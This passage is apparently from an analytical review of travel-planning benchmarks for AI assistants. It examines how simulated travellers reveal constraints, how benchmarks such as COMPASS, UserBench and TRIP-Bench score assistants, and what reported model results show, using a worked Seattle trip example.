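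Xu and colleagues did not let their models run code, and they acknowledge that code or an optimisation program might improve the results. This seems likely, given how well Hao and colleagues' solver did on TravelPlanner. The low scores in AlgoWorlds are evidence about models that work through an optimisation problem in text, but a travel company could give its assistant these tools.

### Whether the best trip is the right standard

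A traveller may prefer a good trip now to the best one after a long search. If each search takes two seconds and the searches run one after another, the 108 searches for Yellowstone take more than three and a half minutes. That wait could be worthwhile to save $200, but many people wouldn't wait that long to save $5.

Qin and colleagues reply that their simulated users explicitly ask for the best, for example by requesting the cheapest option, so an assistant that settles for any acceptable trip has ignored part of the request. This is a good answer for COMPASS's own tasks, but it makes the score less informative about travellers who use "cheapest" loosely and would pay $20 more to avoid a long layover. The simulated users are also told not to judge a proposal by their stated objective, so they never ask whether a cheaper trip exists, though a real bargain hunter might.

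The optimality rate also depends on a trip's rank, while a traveller cares about how much extra the trip costs. If 1,000 feasible trips had nearly equal prices, one that cost $10 more than the best might rank 150th and count as a failure because it fell outside the top tenth. If prices were far apart, a trip in the top tenth might cost $100 more than the best and still count as a success.

One AlgoWorlds measure accounts for the size of the loss by giving 1 to the best answer, 0 to a deliberately mediocre reference answer, and partial credit in between. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.75, which works out to an average of about 0.62 when its answer was feasible but not the best. A similar measure in dollars would be more informative for a traveller than the share of trips in the top tenth.

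Neither of COMPASS's two rates accounts for the traveller's time, so an assistant that finds the best trip at once gets the same score as one that finds it after several rejected proposals. COMPASS separately measures how many extra turns an assistant needs after the user has disclosed everything, in conversations limited to ten turns. GPT-5 needed the fewest. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed substantially more than GPT-4o, although the two were about equally successful.

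Still, penalising every extra question would be a mistake, because a question or two can apparently prevent many bad guesses. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on travel tasks adapted from UserBench, among other subjects. UserBench's options are fixed, so the assistant has little to search for, but it has to learn the traveller's preferences. In the pooled results for 19 of the models, 36% of the choices that assistants recorded in their first reply were wrong, compared with 2% of those they recorded later.

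In the same experiment, simulated travellers sometimes did not want to make a final choice yet. When one wanted to postpone the decision, GPT-6 Luna respected this and satisfied both wishes the traveller had expressed, but it scored zero on the task because it recorded no choice. In another conversation, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car the traveller had asked to keep provisional, and received full marks for the task. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before recording the same car, which satisfied both the traveller and the task's scoring rule.

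Of the 1,501 conversations that scored zero, 1,497 had left at least one choice open, and the other four had two wrong choices. The test makes the conflict sharper than it would be on many booking sites, because every recorded choice is irreversible. A language model played the travellers and judged whether the assistant had met their wishes, so the figures don't show how often real people would want to wait.

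Finally, many travellers give only a budget and a neighbourhood, so the assistant has to supply its own objective. *PriceBench* gave models the same pairs of New York hotels and no instruction about what to favour. GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini's choices averaged $393. Closely related models also differ. At a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices imply a value of $107 for one more point on the ten-point review scale, while those of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano imply $500.

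In one pair, a three-star hotel costs $148 and has a review score of 8.0, while a four-star hotel costs $281 and has a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the three-star hotel, and Phi-4 Mini chose the four-star one. COMPASS could score this choice if the traveller had asked for the lowest price or the highest rating. Otherwise, the better hotel depends on how much she would pay for an extra star, and the assistant would have to ask her.

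## How simulated travellers are built and when they reveal their constraints

Whether it helps an assistant to ask a question depends on how the builders made the simulated traveller. Suppose the assistant in the Seattle example asks, before it searches, whether the hotel must allow free cancellation. The traveller does need this but has not mentioned it yet. Her reply would vary from test to test:

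| Test | What decides when a constraint comes out | Reply to the question about cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | The language model playing the traveller | Probably yes, since the model knows every constraint from the start |
| UserBench | A rule that looks for well-aimed questions | A hint that she does |
| COMPASS | A random draw on each turn | No answer, unless the draw has already released this constraint |
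| TRIP-Bench | A plan of possible changes, with some choice left to the model | Yes if the constraint is on the list for this turn, otherwise something like "I haven't decided" |
| Trip+ | A script | The next message in the script, whatever it says |

### The Seattle trip, one constraint at a time

Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest flight and hotel for three nights. She gives only her budget at first, then says she must arrive by 18:00, and finally says she needs free cancellation.

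| Constraints disclosed so far | Trips that qualify | Cheapest one |
|---|---|---|
| At most $860 | 8 of 9 | F2 with H2, $630 |
| At most $860, arrival by 18:00 | 5 of 9 | F1 with H2, $700 |
| At most $860, arrival by 18:00, free cancellation | 3 of 9 | F1 with H1, $790 |

A new constraint can remove trips but never add any, so the lowest price rises or stays the same. The order in which the traveller reveals her constraints affects which trip is cheapest at each intermediate step, but not at the end. If she mentioned cancellation before the arrival time, the cheapest trip would go from $630 to $720 (F2 with H1) and then to $790, and the assistant would have to replace the flight at the last step instead of the hotel.

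An assistant that answers after the first message proposes the $630 trip. This trip best fits what she has said so far, but it is unsuitable and costs $160 less than the cheapest suitable one. An assistant that waits for the arrival time but not for the cancellation rule proposes the $700 trip, which still has the wrong hotel.

How much an early answer lowers the assistant's score depends on the test. In the main setting of UserBench, only the first option the assistant recommends for each part of the trip counts, so it can't correct a hasty choice of hotel. Qian and colleagues found that smaller models in particular tended to guess early, and that these guesses often failed. COMPASS scores the last proposal in the conversation, and the traveller keeps adding constraints after an early proposal, so the assistant can still recover.

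### One instruction, disclosed as the model likes

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the traveller. Yao and colleagues put the whole instruction in its system prompt, the text that a model receives before a conversation begins. No program records which requirements GPT-4 has mentioned. With the Seattle instruction, it might state all three constraints at once, or state one and leave out the other two until the assistant asks. Its replies vary from run to run, so it might do either with the same instruction.

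The builders can influence when a simulated user reveals a constraint only through the wording of the instruction. For example, the retail customer who is in debt and sad wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The builders wrote in her instruction that the model should mention the two requests together, and that if she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money.

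That last detail matters for scoring because the end-state check accepts only one final database. If an instruction left out the payment method, the customer might choose different cards in two runs, and an assistant that followed her wishes both times would fail once. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues tested each instruction with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those on which the assistant rarely or never succeeded. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one assistant may have biased the tasks.

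Some faults remained after all this. GPT-4o attempted each of the 115 retail tasks once and failed 40. The builders traced four of those failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction, which they then fixed. They examined only the failures, so they could have missed faulty instructions in tasks that GPT-4o passed.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes when its instruction is clear. Yao and colleagues mention weak reasoning, poor memory over long conversations and failure to follow the instruction. In one conversation, the customer approves a lamp that the assistant recommends without checking whether it has the right features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that the assistant has to cope. This is reasonable, but GPT-4, which plays the customer, may not make the same mistakes as real customers, or make them as often.

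### A rule that rewards specific questions

UserBench separates the decision to disclose something from the writing of the reply. Whenever the assistant sends a message, GPT-4o first sorts it into one of four types, and the type determines what happens next:

| The assistant's message | The simulated traveller's reply |
|---|---|
| A specific question about a wish the traveller has | A hint at that wish |
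| A specific question about anything else | A fixed reply: she has no specific preference there yet, or has already mentioned it |
| A vague question, such as whether she has any preferences for the car | A fixed reply: the question is too vague |
| Anything else | Ordinary conversation that reveals nothing |

For a question of the first type, GPT-4o then writes the hint in a separate step. The prompt contains only the conversation and the one wish to hint at, so the model can't reveal the others. Qian and colleagues prepared 902 indirect wordings for 82 wishes, about 11 for each. They call these wishes preferences, but an option that violates one counts as wrong, so they work as hard constraints.

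Each question reveals at most one wish, even if it touches on several. If three messages in a row reveal none, the program picks one of the remaining wishes at random and the traveller brings it up herself. A conversation has at most 20 turns, so this fallback can reveal no more than six wishes. The hardest tasks contain between eight and twelve, so an assistant that never asks a specific question can't learn all of them.

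In the Seattle example, an assistant that asked the simulated traveller when she had to land might learn that she has dinner plans in the city that evening. If it asked whether she had any preferences for the flight, she would tell it to be more specific, whereas most people would probably just answer. The rule gives assistants a reason to ask precise questions, but it also penalises open questions that might work well with a person.

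The rule also depends on GPT-4o sorting the messages correctly. If it mistakes a specific question for a vague one, the traveller withholds a wish that the assistant has properly asked about. Qian and colleagues describe how they validated the indirect wordings but report no error rate for the sorting. The fixed reply to specific questions is the same whether the wish doesn't exist or the traveller has already hinted at it, so an assistant that missed the hint can't tell which applies.

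### A new prompt on every turn

In COMPASS, a program keeps the constraints and rewrites the prompt of the simulated traveller, GPT-5, before each reply. Qin and colleagues leave the constraints that are still hidden out of the prompt altogether. Each reply then comes about as follows:

1. The program makes a random draw to decide whether the traveller should add a constraint. The probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 for a slow traveller, 0.6 and 0.8 for a medium one, and 0.8 and 1.0 for a fast one.
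2. It updates the prompt with the constraints disclosed so far, the result of a check on the assistant's latest proposal, and the outcome of the draw.
3. GPT-5 goes through five points: whether it has a question to answer, a violation to mention, an objective to state, a new constraint to add, or a recommendation to query.
4. It writes the reply in the traveller's assigned style.

If a simulated traveller has m constraints still hidden and reveals one each turn with probability p, she takes m/p turns on average to reveal them all. The Seattle traveller has two constraints to add after her budget, which takes four turns on average with p = 0.5 and about 2.2 with p = 0.9. The chance that she reveals both in the first two replies is p², or 25% with p = 0.5 and 81% with p = 0.9.

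The assistant can't get the simulated traveller in COMPASS to reveal constraints sooner by asking about them. The prompt tells GPT-5 to answer questions only from the constraints and objective it contains, and to ignore any others. An assistant that asks about arrival times and cancellation before it searches therefore gains nothing if those constraints are still hidden. In UserBench, the same questions would be the best strategy. A low COMPASS score may reflect how an assistant searches and revises its plans, but it is weak evidence of whether the assistant asks good questions.

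The assistant can still anticipate some constraints. In one sample task, a solo hiker wants the cheapest six-night stay near Death Valley in August, for at most $1,400. The hiker adds only later that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning. An assistant might have looked for air conditioning anyway, given the August heat. In another sample task, a trip from New York to Yosemite, the opening message already states the maximum drive from the airport, although the task lists it among the constraints to be revealed later.

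The speed of disclosure is one of four characteristics that the program sets at random at the start of a conversation:

| Characteristic | Settings |
|---|---|
| Speed of disclosure | Slow, medium or fast, a third each |
| Trust | Accepts recommendations (80%) or asks the assistant to verify them (20%) |
| Attention | Notices violated constraints (50%) or often overlooks them (50%) |
| Style | Nine, including apologetic, long-winded, aggressive and businesslike |

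This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 108 personas, or types of traveller, which are not equally common. If the nine styles are equally likely, a full run of 281 tasks contains about four conversations with each trusting persona and about one with each questioning persona, far too few to compare individual personas.

The characteristics also overlap. One style describes a traveller who is paranoid about scams and questions everything, and another describes one who demands a justification for every suggestion. Because the program sets trust separately from style, it labels four out of five travellers with these two styles as trusting. All nine styles are fairly extreme, and none describes somebody who is ordinarily polite and writes messages of ordinary length.

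The simulated traveller's attentiveness can also affect whether the assistant passes. Suppose the Seattle traveller has said that she must arrive by 18:00, and the assistant proposes F2 anyway. An attentive traveller objects, which gives the assistant another chance, while an inattentive one may say that the trip looks good. The assistant is therefore more likely to fail with the inattentive traveller, even though it made the same mistake in both conversations.

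### Travellers who change their minds

The release rule in COMPASS only adds constraints, while travellers in TRIP-Bench can also change or withdraw them. For TRIP-Bench, Shen and colleagues had a model arrange requirements in chains of up to three steps, each stricter than the last. A chain might go from a three-star hotel to four stars and then five. A dialogue graph, which maps the changes that can follow one another, guides the conversation, and a program keeps a list of the requirements active on each turn. The simulated user cannot see upcoming changes.

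On each turn, the prompt lists separately the requirements already in force, new requirements, changes to old ones and faults to report. The model chooses at most four items, writes a message expressing them, and returns their ID numbers with it. It may also ask for an explanation, suggest a small edit to the plan or explore an idea, as long as this doesn't contradict the lists. The model therefore has some freedom over when to raise each item, and the ID numbers show which items the message was meant to express.

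In the Seattle table, the price could only rise with each new requirement, but it can fall when the traveller withdraws one. If she decides at the end that she doesn't need free cancellation, the best trip is F1 with H2 again, and the price falls from $790 to $700. An assistant that remembers every requirement but misses the withdrawal would book a trip that costs $90 too much.

Some of the hardest tasks contain two to four requirements that cannot be met until the traveller relaxes her demands. She may do so when the assistant reports the problem, at a point set by the simulator, or at the end. In another set of hard tasks, she states her wishes vaguely and clarifies them only when the assistant asks or gets something wrong.

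But harder tasks don't necessarily reveal their constraints more gradually. An easy task has two to six constraints, with up to four in the first message. A hard task has 11 to 14, typically with eight to 11 in the first message, so the assistant knows most of the problem from the start. The exception is a set of long conversations that start with fewer constraints and add the rest in smaller steps.

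The simulated user must answer questions at once and show impatience if the assistant repeats a question it has answered within the last three rounds. It must also keep to its requirements if the assistant tries to talk it out of them. This last rule keeps the scoring consistent, but the traveller would reject even good advice, such as going $5 over budget for a much better hotel.

Shen and colleagues present TRIP-Bench as a middle way between UserBench and COMPASS. They say UserBench gives the model playing the traveller full instructions and lets it respond freely, while COMPASS follows a fully predefined script. Neither description matches the test's own paper, since UserBench reveals the traveller's wishes by rule and COMPASS reveals them by random draw. TRIP-Bench is more distinctive for the range of changes it allows.

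### Keeping track of what is still in force

Once travellers can cancel requirements, the test needs a reliable record of which ones still apply. Trip+ has a simple formula for this. If Hₜ is the set of hard constraints in force on turn t, Aₜ the constraints the traveller adds on that turn, and Cₜ the ones she cancels, then

Hₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ ∪ Aₜ) \ Cₜ

The active constraints are the old ones plus any the traveller adds, minus any the traveller cancels. Chen and colleagues keep similar records for preferences and for conditions such as the weather.

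Changing a constraint means removing the old one from the set and adding the new one. If the Seattle traveller raises her budget from $860 to $900, F3 with H3, at $895, becomes the fourth feasible trip. If the test added the new limit without removing the old one, it would wrongly reject that trip.

Chen and colleagues decide on these changes before writing any of the traveller's messages. They then turn each change into a natural request and discard any wording that omits a necessary detail or reveals hidden information. In the resulting conversations, the traveller sends three to five messages.

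This makes the record very reliable, but fixed messages don't suit every conversation. For example, a simulated traveller may ask for a different restaurant without saying for which meal. The assistant should ask, but if it changes the wrong meal instead, the next message continues as planned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic messages lack the noise of real dialogue.

### Does the simulator follow its script?

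A live simulated user can depart from its instructions, so some builders have had people check its replies. Qin and colleagues sampled 45 COMPASS conversations and sent 198 of the traveller's replies, not counting opening messages, to an independent annotation service. The annotators compared each reply with the simulator's instructions for that turn.

Qin and colleagues found invented facts in 6.1% of the replies, such as a request for a gym that the script doesn't mention. Another 4.0% contained disclosure failures, in which the traveller left out a constraint that was due or made it sound optional. Only 0.5% contained a mistaken complaint about a proposal, defined as a complaint about a violation that doesn't exist. This figure excludes real violations that an attentive traveller missed. The paper describes the error rates as very low, citing the 4.0% and the 0.5%, but reports the 6.1%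 only in a table.

The annotators also rated how clear the replies were and how well they fitted the conversation, and the median was 4 out of 5 on both scales. At least a quarter of the replies scored 3 or lower for clarity. A 3 means the reply has a minor ambiguity that shouldn't affect the result, and a lower score means it could mislead the assistant.

Shen and colleagues had five volunteers check the simulated travellers' messages in TRIP-Bench. In 20 conversations with 104 turns in total, the messages were consistent with the chosen instructions 98% of the time, which corresponds to two errors. With so few errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 7%. The volunteers also rated 62 turns from the tasks with vague travellers at an average of 4.7 out of 5 for ambiguity and style.

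A small error rate per reply can affect many conversations. If every reply has the same probability e of containing an error, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one error in n replies is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Type of error | Per reply | Conversation of average length in the sample | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS, invented fact | 6.1% | 24% (4.4 replies) | 43% (9 replies) |
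| COMPASS, disclosure failure | 4.0% | 16% (4.4 replies) | 31% (9 replies) |
| TRIP-Bench, instruction not followed | 1.9% | 10% (5.2 replies) | 25% (15 replies) |

The independence assumption is probably wrong. Once a simulated traveller has invented a wish for a gym, the model may well repeat it later in the conversation, which would concentrate the errors in fewer conversations. Since 6.1% of 198 replies is 12, invented facts can have affected at most 12 of the 45 conversations, or 27%. The estimate of 24% is close to that limit, and the true share may be much lower.

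Some of these errors are harmless, but others make the assistant fail a task it handled well. Suppose the Seattle traveller invents a need for breakfast, and only H3 serves it. The assistant proposes F1 with H3 for $835. The scorer has no record of the breakfast requirement, so it treats the trip as $45 too expensive. If she instead fails to mention free cancellation, the assistant proposes the $700 trip and breaks a constraint it was never told about.

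These checks compare the simulator's replies with its instructions, so even a simulator that never made such errors might not behave like a real traveller. A COMPASS traveller who ignores a question about cancellation is following the script correctly, as is a UserBench traveller who calls a question about her car preferences too vague. Qin and colleagues conclude that their results validate the simulator as a realistic tool for testing assistants, but the results mainly show that it usually follows its instructions. The ratings of how well replies fit the conversation also give some evidence that the wording is natural, but not about whether a person would wait until the fourth message to mention an arrival time. The release probabilities and the shares of trusting and attentive travellers are design choices, not estimates from records of people booking trips, and only a comparison with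 people could show how realistic they are.

An unrealistic simulated traveller may make a test either too hard or too easy. If most people state their arrival time at the start, a COMPASS traveller who reveals it late creates extra work that an assistant would rarely face in real use. But a traveller who always knows her exact budget and never wavers under persuasion may be easier to serve than a person who is still deciding what she wants.

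## What late and changing constraints do to assistants

The more turns the simulated traveller in COMPASS took to state all her constraints, the less often the assistant's final proposal ranked in the top 5% of feasible trips. Qin and colleagues found this pattern in both closed and open-weight models.

Slow disclosure may well cause part of this fall, but the grouping also sorts the tasks by difficulty. A traveller with one late constraint and a 50% chance of stating it each turn needs two turns on average to state it. A traveller with three late constraints and a 90% chance needs 3.3, so she tends to end up in a later group even though she discloses faster. The later groups therefore probably contain tasks with more constraints, which are harder whatever the timing. Qin and colleagues found that most models satisfied constraints much less often once a task had more than seven. Late disclosure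 also leaves fewer turns for a new search before the conversation reaches its limit.

Comparing slow, medium and fast travellers directly would have been fairer, and Qin and colleagues could have done so because the program assigns each traveller's speed at random. They did compare trusting travellers this way with suspicious ones, who ask the assistant to check its answer again. GPT-5 reached the top 5% in 55.6% of conversations with trusting travellers and 52.4% with suspicious ones. None of the seven models showed a significant difference, but only about 56 travellers per model would have been suspicious, too few to detect a modest effect.

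### The same request in one message or several

To isolate the effect of slow disclosure, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only how the user reveals it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) does this with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. Each instruction is cut into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The answer is five hours, but an assistant that replies before the user mentions the melting will say three, which is the same kind of mistake as the $630 trip to Seattle.

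None of the tasks involved planning a trip. The closest ones asked the assistant to write tool calls that carried out a user's request. Four of the 15 models scored as follows on these, out of 100:

| Assistant | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
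| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

Splitting the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself, since the scores in the middle column stayed high when assistants received the same pieces in a single list. Across all models and six kinds of task, performance with the list was about 95% of that with the original instruction. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average, even though the conversations gave assistants an advantage by ending in success as soon as any attempt was correct.

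Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). In conversation, the good runs were 16% worse than with the full instruction, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A traveller who makes the same request twice might get one suitable trip and one unsuitable one.

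Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to assistants answering too early and then relying on their own wrong answers. Another of their experiments supports this. After a piece-by-piece conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message and let the assistant try again. GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received all the pieces at once with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation must have made the task harder.

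Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, while adding more made little further difference. If travel works the same way, the first late constraint causes most of the loss in reliability, and the steady fall in performance on COMPASS is due in good part to harder tasks. But this is a small experiment with two old models, and the assistants did not have to search for flights again after each message. In COMPASS, every additional constraint may require a new search, so reliability could plausibly keep falling.

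### Constraints on the whole trip

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) ran a similar experiment on travel and got a more mixed result. It took 120 requests from TravelPlanner, the test of multi-day itineraries, and either stated all the constraints at once or held back one or two for later messages. The models had no tools and received the available flights, hotels and restaurants as text.

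Local constraints, such as room type or cuisine, applied to one part of the trip, while the budget applied to the whole trip. The table shows the share of each kind of constraint that the plans satisfied.

| How the constraints arrived | GPT-4o, budget | GPT-4o, local | Llama 3.1 70B, budget | Llama 3.1 70B, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52% | 66% | 44% | 57% |
| Budget in the second message | 63% | 62% | 67% | 62% |
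| A local constraint in the second message | 47% | 62% | 45% | 63% |
| Local second, budget third | 62% | 65% | 56% | 63% |
| Budget second, local third | 54% | 65% | 52% | 61% |

Revealing some constraints later did not generally hurt performance, and Llama satisfied more constraints of both kinds in every conversation than it did with a single message. This differs from Laban and Hayashi's result probably partly because the first message already contained all but one or two of the constraints, so an assistant that planned early did not have to guess most of the trip. The measure is also more lenient, because a plan that breaks one constraint still gets credit for the others.

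The order of the constraints mattered mainly for the budget. Both models stayed within it more often when it was given last. When a local constraint came after the budget, they were more likely to exceed a budget they had been meeting than to get back within one they had exceeded.

Suppose that in the Seattle example the assistant has chosen F3 with H1 for $850, and the traveller then asks for breakfast, which only H3 serves. Changing just the hotel raises the price to $895, over her $860 limit. To stay within budget, the assistant also has to change the flight to F1, which brings the total down to $835, even though the new request was only about the hotel.

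Oh and colleagues also tested what happens when a late wish conflicts with the budget. In 134 other requests, the traveller added a preference, such as eating at highly rated restaurants, with the words "if possible", but the budget was too low to allow it. GPT-4o broke the budget to accommodate the preference in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to new, less important wishes. This is probably right to some extent, but the figures exaggerate the effect, because both models often broke budgets anyway. In the first experiment, GPT-4o broke 48% of budgets even when it received everything at once. Subtracting one rate from the other would not give the size of the effect, because the two sets of requests differ. Measuring it would require testing the same 134 requests without the added preference.

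Later systems have attempted the multi-turn requests with search tools. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, built one at Google Cloud in which several language-model components divide the work. One rebuilds the list of constraints after every message, another proposes a plan, and a third checks the plan against the list. The system first tries to satisfy a new constraint with the options it has already found, and searches again only if that fails. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, use a coordinator that divides the trip into days, and a program that rejects any booking that would exceed the total budget. They report the share of final plans that satisfied every constraint:

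| System | Local constraint second | Trip-wide constraint second | Local second, trip-wide third | Trip-wide second, local third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one model that alternates reasoning and tool calls), GPT-4 | 29.6% | 26.3% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| ATLAS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 39.6% | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| HiMAP-Travel, Qwen3-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

All three systems did worse with three messages than with two. The comparison is not exact, because the columns cover different numbers of cases (189, 240, 378 and 378). But 378 is twice 189, as it would be if each local case appeared once with a late budget and once with a late change in the number of travellers. If so, the first column has the same mix of requests as the last two, which makes the drop more convincing.

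The order made little difference here, even for the simple ReAct system. The budget effect that Oh and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their two models, or it may be hard to see in a measure that also counts every other kind of failure.

Keeping an explicit list of constraints seems to help. In a trial with live web search and feedback over several turns, Choi and colleagues report that 84% of plans passed for ATLAS, which keeps such a list, compared with 59% for ReAct and 27% for a model working alone. The trial compares whole systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the checking or the extra searches.

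### Travellers who change their minds

So far the traveller has only added constraints. In TRIP-Bench, which Shen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, travellers also withdraw requests or switch between plans, in conversations of up to 15 user turns. The benchmark has an easy set, a medium set and four hard sets: long dialogues, rollbacks (where the trip is impossible until the traveller withdraws some requirements), ambiguous wishes and merged plans. In the merged-plan set, the traveller works on two similar itineraries, switches between them, and may ask the assistant to combine them.

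Combining parts of two feasible plans can produce one that is over budget. In the Seattle example, F3 with H1 and F1 with H3 are both feasible, but a traveller who wants the flight from the first and the hotel from the second would pay $895, which is more than her budget allows. The assistant should tell her this instead of joining the two parts.

The table shows results for three models with reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the loose score, which allows a few faults in the plan, followed by the strict score, which allows none.

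| Set | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% / 49% | 71% / 31% | 42% / 11% |
| Medium | 55% / 13% | 41% / 9% | 16% / 0% |
| Long dialogues | 44% / 14% | 36% / 2% | 16% / 0% |
| Rollbacks | 18% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Ambiguous wishes | 20% / 0% | 26% / 0% | 18% / 0% |
| Merged plans | 36% / 10% | 20% / 2% | 10% / 0% |
| Overall | 45.0% / 18.5% | 40.0% / 10.5% | 20.0% / 2.8% |

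GPT-5.2 had the best overall scores of the models tested, but no model produced a faultless plan in the rollback or ambiguous sets. If each hard set has 50 tasks, as the overall scores imply, a model with a 5% chance of success on each task would still score 0% in about one of every 13 runs. The loose scores are more useful for comparing models on these sets.

The hard sets also have longer trips and more requirements than the easy one, so the gap between hard and easy scores doesn't measure the effect of users changing their minds. Comparing the hard sets with each other is somewhat better, since they come from the same pool of hard tasks. GPT-5.2's loose score was 26 points lower with rollbacks than in the long dialogues. Even this difference might have come from the final requirements rather than the changes along the way.

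Shen and colleagues have a more direct test, though only for DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave it the tasks in a single message, in the usual conversation, and in a conversation where the traveller never reported mistakes. These are its loose scores:

| Set | Single message | Conversation | Conversation without reports of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79% | 71% | 68% |
| Medium | 53% | 41% | 32% |
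| Long dialogues | 30% | 36% | 25% |
| Rollbacks | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wishes | 32% | 26% | 25% |
| Merged plans | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Overall | 46.3% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The rollback tasks were just as hard for DeepSeek-V3.2 when given in a single message, and its strict score was 0% both ways. Its low score in this set is therefore poor evidence that withdrawn requests confuse it, because it could rarely plan the trip even without them. Conversation lowered its scores more in the merged-plan set, where the loose score fell from 30% to 20%, and in the medium set. In the long dialogues, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better than with a single message, but the six-point difference is only three tasks out of 50.

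The last column suggests that the traveller's corrections matter a great deal. Without them, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed none of the rollback or merged-plan tasks. Shen and colleagues write that conversation lowers scores by more than 20 points on the two hardest sets, but among the hard sets the table shows a drop that large only for merged plans without corrections. The column may also cover fewer tasks. Without corrections, DeepSeek-V3.2's strict score for the long dialogues was 8.3%, which is impossible with 50 tasks but would fit one success in 12 or four in 48.

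DeepSeek-V3.2 did about 10 points better on average with a single message than in conversation on constraints that involve the whole itinerary, such as visiting attractions in a sensible order and during opening hours. On local constraints, such as a hotel's cancellation policy or a particular cuisine, its results in conversation were competitive. Shen and colleagues explain that local constraints seldom change and that the traveller's feedback can correct them one at a time. An opening-hours problem is harder to repair because moving one visit affects the next. This fits what Oh and colleagues found with budgets, although the models and tasks are different.

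Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's overall loose score in TRIP-Bench fell from 45.0% to 13.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 40.0% to 18.5%. Laban and Hayashi found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in conversation as other models did. These results are compatible, because reasoning may make an assistant much better at planning a trip without protecting it from the effects of learning the requirements gradually.

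Training on similar conversations also helps. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B first on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning. They based the reward for each turn on how much the plan had improved since the previous turn, so the model was not rewarded again for earlier progress. Before training, it scored 0% on both the easy and medium sets. Afterwards, its loose scores were 49% and 40%, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. But the training tasks came from the same generator as the test, so the model may have improved partly by learning the generator's rules and how its simulated traveller behaves.

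### Asking about preferences and choosing well

In UserBench, the traveller's wishes don't change, but the assistant has to draw them out with specific questions. One would expect the assistants that learn the most to choose best. Qian and colleagues measured both, first allowing one choice for each part of the trip and then allowing several:

| Assistant | Wishes revealed, one choice | Score, one choice | Wishes revealed, several choices | Score, several choices |
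|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.329 | 15% | 0.710 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0.317 | 37% | 0.673 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 0.307 | 42% | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 0.210 | 17% | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 0.198 | 32% | 0.372 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 0.125 | 15% | 0.311 |

In both the one-choice and several-choice settings, Claude 4 Sonnet learned more about the traveller than GPT-4o but scored lower. GPT-4o learned only about half as much with several choices as with one, but its score more than doubled. The traveller also volunteered some of the revealed wishes after the assistant had failed to ask about them. Claude 4 Sonnet, which did best at asking, drew out only 26% of the wishes through its own questions in the one-choice setting.

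An assistant can do well without knowing much because of how the test is scored. For each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel, the search returns 18 options. Three satisfy every wish. The cheapest of these is the best option and earns 1.0, while the other two earn 0.8. The remaining 15 earn nothing. Ten of them break at least one wish, and five are noise, such as a 1,000-hour flight for a million dollars. Qian and colleagues' summary of the test lists the best option separately from the three correct ones, but their definitions make clear that it is one of the three.

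An assistant that picked one option at random for each part would therefore score

(1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8) / 18 ≈ 0.14

on average. If it could recognise the noise, it would choose among 13 options and score 0.20. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B were at about this level with one choice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was below even the lower figure. This is possible because the calculation assumes that the assistant gets the search right and answers for every part, which a real assistant may fail to do. The three leading models were clearly above chance, though a score of about 0.3 still means that most of their choices were wrong.

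When the assistant can give several options, only the best of them counts and wrong ones cost nothing. If it names k of n options at random, its expected score is

0.8 × [1 − C(n − k, 3) / C(n, 3)] + 0.2 × k/n

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of missing all three correct options. Finding any of them is worth 0.8, and finding the best one adds another 0.2.

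| Options named at random | Expected score, all 18 options | Expected score, noise excluded |
|---|---|---|
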